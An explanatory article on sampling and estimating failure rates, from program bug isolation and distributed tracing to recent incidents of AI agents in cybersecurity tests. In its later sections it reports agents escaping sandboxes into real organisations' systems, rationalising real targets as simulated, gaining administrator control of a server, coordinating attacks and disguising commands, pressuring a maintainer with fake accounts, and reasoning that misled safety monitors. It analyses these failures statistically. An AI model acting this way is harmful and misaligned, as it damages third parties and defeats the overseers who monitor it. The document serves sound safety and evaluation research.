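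Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003), in *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, proposed collecting a little information from every run instead of a lot from the failed ones. Their software adds thousands of small checks to a program, such as whether a function returned a negative number, zero or a positive number. Each time the program reaches a check, it has a small chance, such as 1 in 1,000, of performing it. At the end of the run, the program sends back how many times the checks found each condition true and whether the run crashed. The report stays about the same size however long the run lasts, but it does not show the order of events.

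The sampling has to be random. If a loop contained two checks and the program ran every hundredth one, it would always run the same check. Drawing a random number at every check would be slow, so the program picks at random how many checks to skip before the next sample. Until that sample is near, it runs a faster copy of the code that contains no checks.

The researchers first tested this on ccrypt, an encryption program with a known bug. They ran it 2,990 times with random inputs, and 88 runs crashed. Of the 1,710 conditions they counted, 45 were true in at least one observed crash. With only crash reports, a programmer would have had to consider all 45. Removing every condition that also appeared in a successful run left two. One was that an output file already existed, and the other, which caused the crashes, was that the user's reply was empty.

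The existing file is only a precondition for the crash, since the program doesn't crash if the user answers the prompt normally. It stayed on the list because the random checks had not yet recorded it in a successful run. More runs would eventually have removed it.

This elimination works only if the condition always leads to a crash. In bc, a calculator program, a bug wrote data past the end of a block of memory. The researchers observed the faulty condition in 320 runs, 66 of which did not crash. They therefore fitted a logistic regression to counts from 4,390 runs. Its five strongest predictors all pointed to the faulty line, where the bug had gone unnoticed since at least 1992. The exact faulty condition ranked only 240th, partly because many other predictors carried nearly the same information.

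Checking every condition every time slowed bc by 13%. Sampling 1 in 100 checks reduced the slowdown to 6%, and sampling 1 in 1,000 reduced it to 0.5%. For ccrypt, the slowdown at 1 in 1,000 was under 4%. With sparse sampling, rare events take many runs to observe. If an event happens once in 100 runs and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, it takes about 230,000 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once. The researchers estimated that a program as widely used as Microsoft Word would be run that many times in 19 minutes.

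### Failure, Context and Increase

In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), Liblit, Naik and colleagues replaced the regression with simpler scores. For a condition P, let F(P) be the number of failed runs in which the program observed P to be true, and S(P) the number of successful ones. "P observed" means that the program carried out the check at least once, whatever the result. The scores are

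Failure(P) = F(P) / (F(P) + S(P))

Context(P) = F(P observed) / (F(P observed) + S(P observed))

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

Failure is the risk that a run fails when the condition is true. Context is the risk of failure across all runs that reached the check, and Increase is Failure minus Context.

Their example is a short piece of code that tests whether a pointer, *f*, is empty. If it is, the code sets *x* to 0 and then tries to use the pointer, which crashes the program. Suppose 1,000 runs reach the test and carry out every check. The pointer is empty in 50 of them, all of which crash, and another 30 crash later because of an unrelated bug.

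| | *f* is empty | *x* is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that reached the check | 80 | 50 |
| Successful runs that reached the check | 920 | 0 |
| Failed runs with the condition | 50 | 50 |
| Successful runs with the condition | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 100% | 100% |
| Context | 8% | 100% |
| Increase | 92 points | 0 |

Both conditions appear in the same 50 crashes and in no successful run, so even knowing their background rates would not help tell them apart. Context distinguishes them because every run that reaches the line where *x* becomes 0 is already going to crash.

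A condition with an Increase of zero can still be a good warning sign. Here, *x* being 0 predicts a crash perfectly. Failure is the useful score for an operator who wants an alert, while a programmer looking for the cause needs Increase.

Increase is positive exactly when, among runs that carried out the check, the condition is more common in failed runs than in successful ones (s/q is above 1 in the earlier notation). The size of Increase also depends on the failure rate, so an analyst who has only a sample of the successful runs needs to weight them before calculating any of the three scores.

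Context also helps with a bias from sampling. At a sampling rate of 1 in 100, a run that reaches a check 100 times has a 63% chance of performing it at least once, compared with 1% for a run that reaches it once. If failing runs tend to repeat the same code, Failure will be too high for conditions in that code. Context will also be too high, and the two errors cancel exactly for a condition that is always true in that code.

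### Results on five programs

The 2005 study tested each program on about 32,000 random inputs. It sampled common checks at rates as low as 1 in 100 and carried out rare ones every time. The table shows how many conditions remained after the study dropped those whose Increase was not clearly above zero, and how many remained after it then removed duplicates.

| Program | Failed runs | Successful runs | Conditions at first | After Increase test | Final list | Bugs located |
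|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS (plagiarism detector) | 5,598 | 26,299 | 202,998 | 2,740 | 21 | 7 of 9 planted |
| ccrypt | 10,316 | 20,684 | 58,720 | 50 | 2 | 1 known |
| bc | 7,802 | 23,198 | 298,482 | 147 | 2 | 1 known |
| EXIF (image software) | 2,211 | 30,789 | 156,476 | 272 | 3 | 3 new |
| Rhythmbox (music player) | 19,431 | 12,530 | 857,384 | 537 | 15 | 2 new |

The method didn't miss any bugs that caused failures in MOSS. Of the two remaining bugs, one never occurred, and the other occurred but never caused a failure.

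MOSS also shows why frequency among failures is a poor guide. The next table gives three of its conditions. *Importance* is the harmonic mean of Increase and log F(P)/log(number of failed runs), so a condition scores highly only if both are high. The last column follows from the published counts.

| Condition | Failed runs | Successful runs | Increase | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `language != 15` | 5,045 | 22,554 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
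| `language > 16` | 1,585 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.84 |
| `last_token < filesbase` | 23 | 0 | 0.935 | 0.52 |

The condition in the top row appeared in 90% of failed runs, but also in 86% of successful ones. The condition in the bottom row always preceded a failure but covered only a small part of one bug. To build the final list, the algorithm picks the condition with the highest Importance, discards every run in which it was true, and repeats. This stops a common bug from filling the list with near-duplicate conditions and hiding rarer bugs.

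Detailed crash records often could not replace these counts. Liblit and colleagues found that the stack trace, a list of the functions active at the moment of the crash, helped locate the cause in only about half the cases. One EXIF crash happened while the program was saving a file, but the mistake was in the code that had loaded it.

Identifying a bug took between 10 and 40 failed runs that showed the relevant condition. Most bugs needed at most 3,000 runs, including successful ones, but one rare EXIF bug needed 21,000. The failure rates in these tests ranged from 7% to 61%, far higher than in most released software. If a bug causes one failure in a million runs, collecting the same 10 to 40 failures would take 10 to 40 million runs. The counts also cover only conditions that someone chose in advance, so testing a new possible warning sign requires new data.

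### Deciding at the start or at the end

A single request to a large online service may pass through dozens of programs on different machines, so engineers need more than counts. They record the request's path in a *trace*, made up of *spans* that each describe one piece of work. Storing every trace is expensive, so most services keep a sample.

In *head sampling*, the system decides at random whether to record each request as it arrives. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tracing tool Jaeger keeps 0.1% of requests by default and that some large services keep as few as 0.001%. Like a collider's zero-bias sample, this sample is unbiased but contains very few rare failures.

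In *tail sampling*, the system records a trace of every request and decides whether to keep it after the request finishes. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets widely used standards for this kind of data, gives the examples of keeping every trace that contains an error and selecting traces by duration. Sampling this way captures the failures but distorts the comparison with successful requests.

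In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 1,000 fail and another 10,000 succeed slowly. The warning sign is a repeated database call, which appears in 60% of failures, 40% of slow successes and 2% of the rest. A tail sampler keeps all the failed and slow requests, and perhaps a random 1% of the others.

| | All requests | Failed and slow only | With random 1%, unweighted | With random 1%, weighted |
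|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate q | 2.4% | 40% | 21% | 2.4% |
| Risk given the sign | 2.5% | 13% | 13% | 2.5% |

Without the random 1%, no weighting can correct the estimates, because fast successful requests would have no chance of being kept. An example in OpenTelemetry's documentation, *Tail Based Sampling at an activity (span) level*, combines a random head sample with every failed operation.

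### Recording the probability with the data

To make weighting possible, OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification stores each trace's recording probability in the trace itself. Each trace has a random number R between 0 and 2⁵⁶, and each sampler has a threshold T. The sampler keeps the trace if R is at least T, and writes T into a field called `th`. The weight, which OpenTelemetry calls the *adjusted count*, is

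weight = 2⁵⁶ / (2⁵⁶ − T)

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives an example in which the field contains `c`, meaning a threshold three-quarters of the way up the range. The sampler keeps a quarter of traces, so each kept trace has a weight of 4, the same as an event kept with a prescale of 4.

All samplers use the same random number R for a given trace, so the smaller samples are subsets of the larger ones, as with ATLAS's linked triggers. In OpenTelemetry's example, one service keeps every request, another keeps 1 in 10 and a third keeps 1 in 1,000. With a shared R, 1 trace in 1,000 is complete, compared with 1 in 10,000 if each service chose independently. Similarly, if one stage keeps 10% of traces and a later stage keeps 1%, the final weight is 100, not 1,000. Later samplers can raise the recorded threshold but never lower it.

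The specification is still in development, and the weight is undefined for traces without a threshold. Tail samplers are particularly difficult because several rules can select the same trace. An optional feature of OpenTelemetry's tail sampler now combines the matching rules and writes the resulting threshold into the trace.

Other tools also have to use the weights. GitHub user yuanyuanzhao3 pointed out in a request that the OpenTelemetry component that turns spans into statistics counted each span as one. With 1% sampling, its totals would be a hundred times too low. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* describes software that reads the threshold and uses it to estimate the original totals.

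### Keeping everything for a short time

Tail sampling also puts a heavy load on the network because every machine sends all its data to a central collector. Zhang and colleagues built Hindsight, which leaves the data on the machines that produced it. Each machine writes its part of every trace into a fixed block of memory and overwrites the oldest traces when the block fills. If a program detects an error or an unusually slow request, it fires a trigger. Hindsight then follows links between the machines that handled the request and collects all the parts before they are overwritten. The researchers call this *retroactive sampling* and compare it to a dashcam that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt.

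Hindsight was tested on 93 simulated services modelled on traffic at Alibaba, with a random 1% of requests marked as problems. It captured at least 99% of these at every load, up to 14,000 requests a second, and reduced the system's maximum speed by less than 3.5%. Ordinary tail sampling captured nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because the overloaded system dropped parts of the traces.

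Losing parts of traces can introduce its own bias. If a collector loses 10% of spans at random, a trace with 5 spans has a 59% chance of surviving intact, but one with 50 spans has only a 0.5% chance. An analyst who discards incomplete traces will therefore over-represent requests with few spans. When Hindsight is overloaded, it instead drops whole traces, chosen by a hash of their IDs, so the choice doesn't depend on their content.

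The trigger has to fire before the data expires. With 10 megabytes of memory per machine, a delay of half a second reduced the share of complete traces to 58%. With 100 megabytes, the share stayed above 90% for delays of up to three seconds. The researchers estimate that the default of 1 gigabyte allows about a minute of delay.

Retroactive sampling reduces the overhead of recording failures in full, but if only problems fire the trigger, the archive is as biased as one from tail sampling. Hindsight can also fire triggers at random when requests arrive, which adds an ordinary head sample. Another option is to save the requests that came just before a problem. These could serve as matched comparisons but, like the matched baselines in the driving studies, they are a poor basis for estimating q.

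### Applying these methods to AI agents

The recording format carries over most directly to AI agents. OpenTelemetry has draft conventions for describing an agent's model calls and tool calls as spans, so a developer can store a run as a trace and record its sampling probability in the same field. Retroactive sampling is also reaching standard tools. VictoriaMetrics (2026) gave a conference presentation on a version for OpenTelemetry that uses much less network traffic, processing and memory than tail sampling.

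Simple counters work for signs that ordinary code can detect, such as a blocked command, a repeated tool call or an edit to a test file. A developer who counts these in every run can get q by subtracting the failed runs from the total. Many other signs, such as an agent misdescribing its own work, require a person or a model to read the transcript. Checking every run for them may cost too much, so the developer needs a random sample of full records.

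Context is also useful for agents, although someone has to decide what counts as reaching the check. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs fail. The agent meets a permission error in 500 runs, and 150 of those fail. It apologises in 300 of those 500 runs, and 90 of the 300 fail. It never apologises in other runs. A run with an apology has a 30% risk of failure, 15 times the average, but so does a run with a permission error. If meeting the error counts as reaching the check, the apology's Increase is zero, so training the agent not to apologise would probably not prevent failures.

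The time limit on retroactive sampling is a bigger obstacle for agents than for web requests. A program can detect a slow response at once, but a user may not notice for days that an agent deleted the wrong file. A one-minute buffer would be too short, so the developer would have to keep complete transcripts on disk for weeks before discarding most of them. A permanent random sample of, say, 1% of runs would still provide comparison runs after the rest have been deleted.

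## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for security incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had kept months of test transcripts, so it could search them for failures that nobody had noticed at the time. It began searching after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models under test had escaped a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

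According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review started on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude entered an organisation's real systems. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the test environments, which came from an outside partner called Irregular, had been misconfigured and left the connection open.

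In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the count. The July review had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

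Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning episodes from training, tests unrelated to security, and logs from subagents. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) before Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

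### Why "three in 141,006" is not a failure rate

ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reported that Claude had escaped three times in more than 141,000 exercises. Dividing those figures gives about 1 in 47,000, but this is not a failure rate per run, because the three incidents took place in six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise, and Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were each involved in one run. A seventh run, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

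| Failures counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs reviewed in July | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs reviewed in July | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| 6 runs | 600 runs with an open connection (invented figure) | 1 in 100 |

The apparent rate falls by a factor of about 2,900 between the second row and the third, even though Anthropic had found one more failure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added transcripts in which an incident was much less likely, many of which were not complete runs, and not because Claude behaved better.

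An article on btw.media objected that 141,006 is the scope of a review, and that the runs differed in model, date and configuration. The most important difference is whether a run had a working route to the internet, because a run without one could not have produced this failure however badly the model behaved. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, so probably only a small part of the 141,006 runs had the faulty set-up, but Anthropic has not published the number.

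An open connection was not enough to cause an incident either. In three of the four incidents, the model had first failed to break into its intended target or lost contact with it. The internal research model's target shut down after 24 hours, as its settings required, and the early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off contact with its target. A useful failure rate would cover only runs with an open connection and a blocked task. That rate could be high, because when Anthropic replayed key moments from the incidents, the models often went ahead with the attack again.

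The six runs are also not independent evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's, and that near-match was present every time the exercise ran. The model's four failures in this exercise would be a failure rate of 100% if Anthropic ran it four times, but 1% if Anthropic ran it 400 times.

### What the search could have missed

Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, pointed out that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking for them (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). The organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves, so the number of known incidents depends on how well the search worked.

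The search found all four known incidents again, but four successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%. Those incidents are also an easy test, because Anthropic designed the search after finding them. The July review found three incidents and the wide search found four, including the same three, so the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4/3 = 4, with none missed. This estimate is falsely reassuring, because an incident with unusually faint traces could escape both searches.

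The first stage excluded about 472 million transcripts from the second. The usual check is to read a random sample of the excluded transcripts, which Anthropic does not report having done. If its staff read 100,000 of them and found no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three, or about 14,000 incidents among the 472 million. If the first stage had missed only ten incidents, staff would have to read about 122 million excluded transcripts (26%) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

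Reviewers could learn more from reading 100,000 transcripts if they chose ones where an incident is plausible. If a million of the discarded transcripts came from cybersecurity tests, and reviewers found no incidents in 100,000 of those, they could put an upper limit of about 30 on the number missed in the whole million. The other 471 million would remain unchecked, but most of them probably came from runs with no route to the internet.

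Estimating how often a common warning sign occurs requires reading far fewer transcripts. If 2% of transcripts show the sign, a random sample of 2,000 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

METR may be able to say more about what Anthropic missed. It agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. No findings from that investigation had appeared by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an internal Anthropic report from August, so it is not an independent check of the transcripts.

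### Biased reasoning in the failed runs

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it believed Claude's claim that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and named recklessness and *biased reasoning* as the two recurring problems. Biased reasoning meant that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on. It is a plausible warning sign because it appears in the transcript before most of the harm.

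Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for this bias by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from its run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning treated the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of actions, didn't address the question in 27%, and clearly called them real in 1%, or three cases. (Three cases are 1% of about 300 actions, while the whole run had 1,881, so the percentages probably cover only some of them.)

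The internal research model was less one-sided. While checking whether the internet was real, it classified 38% of the evidence as simulated, 31% as real and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Separate copies of the model classified 66% of the same evidence as real. Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but it described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages.

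How often the sign preceded a failure depends on how the sign is defined. If it is a claim that the environment is simulated, it appeared in 2 of the 7 failed runs. If it is any argument that a real target was legitimate, it appeared in at least 5, since Anthropic's July account describes such an argument in two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Even if those four runs did not overlap, 2 out of 7 would be compatible with a true share from 4% to 71%.

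Anthropic also identified the sign by reading these same runs. Analysts who look for a common feature in a few failures will usually find one, so only new failures can give a fair estimate of s.

### Background rates from training

Unlike most developers, Anthropic also looked for biased reasoning in ordinary training episodes. These episodes can serve as comparison runs because the wide search for security incidents included training environments and found no further incidents.

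A language model judge flagged an episode if the model under training recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. For five models, each at an early, middle and late stage of training, it flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes. The most common form in Mythos 5's training, at 42% of flagged episodes, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. Only 0.5% involved arguing that the situation wasn't real.

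Multiplying that 0.5% by Mythos 5's overall rate of 1.7% to 3.4% gives 0.009% to 0.017% of all its training episodes. A separate scan found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The two figures are fairly close for such rare behaviour, given that the definitions differ.

The 0.025% came mostly from tasks in which the model operated mock websites and applications. For those tasks, Anthropic graded a sample of episodes from each family and weighted each family's results by its total number of episodes, as a collider physicist would. The estimated rate for Mythos 5 was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late in training. The value of q for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of 26, depending on which episodes serve as the comparison.

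### Can these figures be combined into a risk?

The next table applies Bayes' rule to each definition of the sign. It uses 2% as a typical rate for the milder forms and takes the failure rate f from each of the two searches.

| Definition of the sign | Share of failed runs (s) | Rate in training (q) | s/q | Risk if f is 6 in 141,006 | Risk if f is 7 in 481 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is simulated", with bad conduct | 2 of 7 | 0.025% | 1,143 | 4.6% | 0.0017% |
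| Any convenient argument | 5 of 7 | 2% | 36 | 0.15% | 0.00005% |

The highest result is almost 90,000 times the lowest, and there is no good reason to prefer any of the four. Uncertainty about f accounts for a factor of about 2,900, and the definition of the sign accounts for the rest. Better counts could narrow the range, but they would not be enough to make the estimate sound, because s and q measure different behaviours.

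A model that called its surroundings simulated was right in training but wrong in the incidents, where it had strong evidence that they were real. The training episodes show how often a model uses a simulation as an excuse, but not how often it explains away evidence of a real target, because the training tasks had no real targets.

The milder forms do not match any more closely. Anthropic found nothing in training that approached the severity of the Mythos 5 incident, but it defined severity by the outcome of the reasoning, so severe biased reasoning could hardly appear in a harmless run. Its background rate would be close to zero, and the risk of harm after it close to 100%, for any model. A usable sign has to be defined by what the model writes, so that a reviewer can recognise it without knowing how the run ended.

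Anthropic's results also suggest that the mild forms of biased reasoning are a poor proxy for the severe form. Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos 5.1 had almost the same rate of mild biased reasoning in training, between 2.4% and 2.9%. But in simulated tests designed to provoke the severe form, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models and Mythos 5.1 was the best.

The failed runs were also very long, each taking about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A sign that appeared at random in 2% of 50-action episodes would appear in 53% of runs as long as Mythos 5's. The 72% measured for Mythos 5 cannot go into the formula because it is a share of actions within one run, while the training rates are shares of episodes.

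The classifier's mistakes also matter, especially for rare behaviour. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless episodes, those errors would account for four-fifths of a 0.025% rate. Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs, which helps catch false alarms but not misses. They trust comparisons between conditions more than an absolute rate from one classifier, but Bayes' rule requires the absolute rate.

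A better source for q would be harmless runs of the same kind of exercise. Anthropic built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise and ran it 150 times with Mythos 5. The model did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, and in every one of those it treated at least part of the situation as fake. That leaves about 27 harmless runs. Counting how many of them contain the same claim would fill the empty cell of the two-by-two table, but Anthropic's assessment does not give that count. The result would still need to be interpreted cautiously, because the model would again have been right about the simulation.

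### A monitor that the sign misled

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One, an offline monitor, reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In the Mythos 5 run, it flagged about 1% of actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harming nobody.

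If such a monitor decides which runs get a full record, runs with the sign are less likely to be recorded, whereas the earlier archive kept all of them. Suppose that biased reasoning appears in 60 of 100 failed runs and in 20% of runs that end well. Suppose also that the monitor saves 90% of the failures without the sign but only 10% of those with it. The archive then holds 36 failures without the sign and 6 with it, so the sign appears to come before 14% of failures instead of 60%. Since 14% is below the 20% among good runs, biased reasoning looks like evidence of safety, even though seeing it triples the odds that a run will fail.

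Weights of 10 for the failures with the sign and 1.11 for the others would restore the true numbers. But those weights can't be calculated from the archive, because it doesn't show how many failures the monitor let through. The developer needs failures found in some other way, like the events recorded by a collider's reference trigger. Anthropic has published this test for three runs, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to estimate a recording probability.

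Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a general solution. The offline monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm it had done. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. One option is to apply the monitor to each run both with and without the reasoning, and save the runs flagged either way, along with a random sample of all runs.

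The monitor flags individual actions, so a rule is also needed to decide which runs to save. If 1% means 1% of all 1,881 actions, the monitor flagged about 19 of them, and a rule that saves any run with at least one flag would have kept the transcript. But if the monitor falsely flagged just one action in 1,000, a harmless run of the same length would have an 85% chance of being saved too. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse illustrate this trade-off, since they would have blocked all three incidents but flag so much in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic does not use them there.

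The effect has appeared in more than one monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, describes a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. Exame adds that in other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they had missed without it.

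### OpenAI's earlier warning signs

OpenAI also reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident. Its August 2026 technical report traces the first sign to 20 April, when agents wrote an unexpected file to an internal server meant only to supply them with software. In May, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through that server, and other agents began leaving one another notes on it. Some agents had got online by 26 May. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around then.

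On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

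Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several of these signs, and the company accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response. An alert looks more significant once people know what followed, and OpenAI's report does not count similar alerts that led to nothing. The decision to continue still looks poor because, beyond the alert itself, the responders had already found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network.

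OpenAI also searched millions of past runs for related behaviour, using methods it had improved with hindsight. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but the more serious kind rose sharply. The report charts these trends but does not state the rates in its text, and it does not compare runs that ended in an intrusion with runs that did not. The trends are still useful because, if q changes during training, comparison runs from an earlier version of a model will give the wrong value for a later one.

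One pair of figures does allow a comparison. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board:

(0.93/0.22) / (0.07/0.78) ≈ 47

Both percentages come from the same test and count the same thing, so this ratio is more reliable than anything in the table for biased reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the agents discussed, so the ratio doesn't give the probability that an unsolved task would come up. Reasoning time may also explain part of the effect, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, and an agent with an impossible task has no solution to stop at.

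METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. If using the board is the warning sign, about 58% of the agents that showed it went on to attack.

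Their transcripts cover only agents that showed this sign, so they cannot be used to estimate how often other agents reasoned the same way and then stopped. The 700 attackers also worked together, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They are therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for predicting what would happen on another message board.

Some of the records were unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true if the logs correctly stored commands that did something other than what they appeared to do.

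Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It does not report how often the system raises alerts about harmless runs.

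## Replayed runs after the UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident during a single evaluation of 122 runs. Its staff could review every run, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had to search millions of transcripts for failures.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the evaluation, which gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block misuse so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one test machine through an anonymity network. An agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

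Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the full set with automated scans and manual reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What 122 runs show that one alert cannot

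The alerted run alone can't give a failure rate because there is no total number of runs to divide by. The full set of runs gives a rate for each model. The intervals below use an exact method because the usual ± formula is unreliable with so few failures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10%–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1%–15% |
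| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0%–8% |

If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 2% of the time. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the five other models averaged about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a failure rate as high as 34%.

The full set also shows that the alert exposed only one of ten runs, a detection rate of 10% with an interval from 0.3% to 45%. Traffic through the anonymity network set off the alert, so that traffic would appear in every failure in an archive of alerted runs, however rare it was in the other failures. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

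The 34 Mythos 5 runs without unsanctioned actions can serve as unweighted comparison runs because the institute kept everything. Suppose reviewers found a warning sign in 6 of the 9 failures and 8 of the other 34 runs. The background rate q would be 24% (interval 11% to 41%). The risk of failure would be 43% with the sign (18% to 71%) and 10% without it (2% to 27%), for an odds ratio of 6.5 (1.3 to 32). Having the complete set removes the bias from selective recording, but estimates from 43 runs are still imprecise.

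Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used this material. If three of the nine Mythos 5 runs had failed only because of it, the rate for isolated runs would be closer to 6 in 43, or 14%. Some prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. The error can't explain every failure, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions, but comparing runs with and without it would show how much it contributed.

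### Missing reasoning

Many signs, such as a model convincing itself that its target is simulated, appear only in its written reasoning. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a passage from the institute's technical report in which the AI assigned to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused because the reasoning was about deceiving people.

A reviewer who sees only summaries would then miss evidence mostly from failed runs. If a sign appeared in 60% of failures and refusals hid it in half of those, the reviewer would see it in only 30%. Better-behaved runs would trigger few refusals, so q would hardly change, and the sign would look half as informative as it is.

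For the institute's October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the full, unsummarised reasoning of every model they studied. Only a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the transcripts without redactions. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that there is no clear way to verify whether a model's reasoning reflects what drives its actions.

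### How replay produces comparison runs

An investigator who has only a few failures can make more data from them by *replay*:

1. Choose a point in a recorded run, and give the model everything that it had in its context at that point.
2. Let the model continue many times. Models pick their words partly at random, so the continuations differ.
3. Stop each continuation after a fixed number of steps, and note whether it contains the warning sign and whether it fails.
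4. Compare the failure rates with and without the sign.

Suppose a run is replayed 200 times from the same point. The sign appears in 120 of the continuations, and 90 of those fail. Of the 80 without the sign, 20 fail. The risk of failure from that point in that run is therefore 75% with the sign and 25% without it. Unlike the case-crossover comparison from the driving studies, replay can produce continuations that don't fail.

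The sign might still have no effect of its own and only accompany some other difference between the continuations. To test for an effect, the investigator can edit the context to add or remove the sign, then replay both versions. Any difference beyond chance comes from the edit, but the edit may also make the context unnatural, which could itself change the model's behavior.

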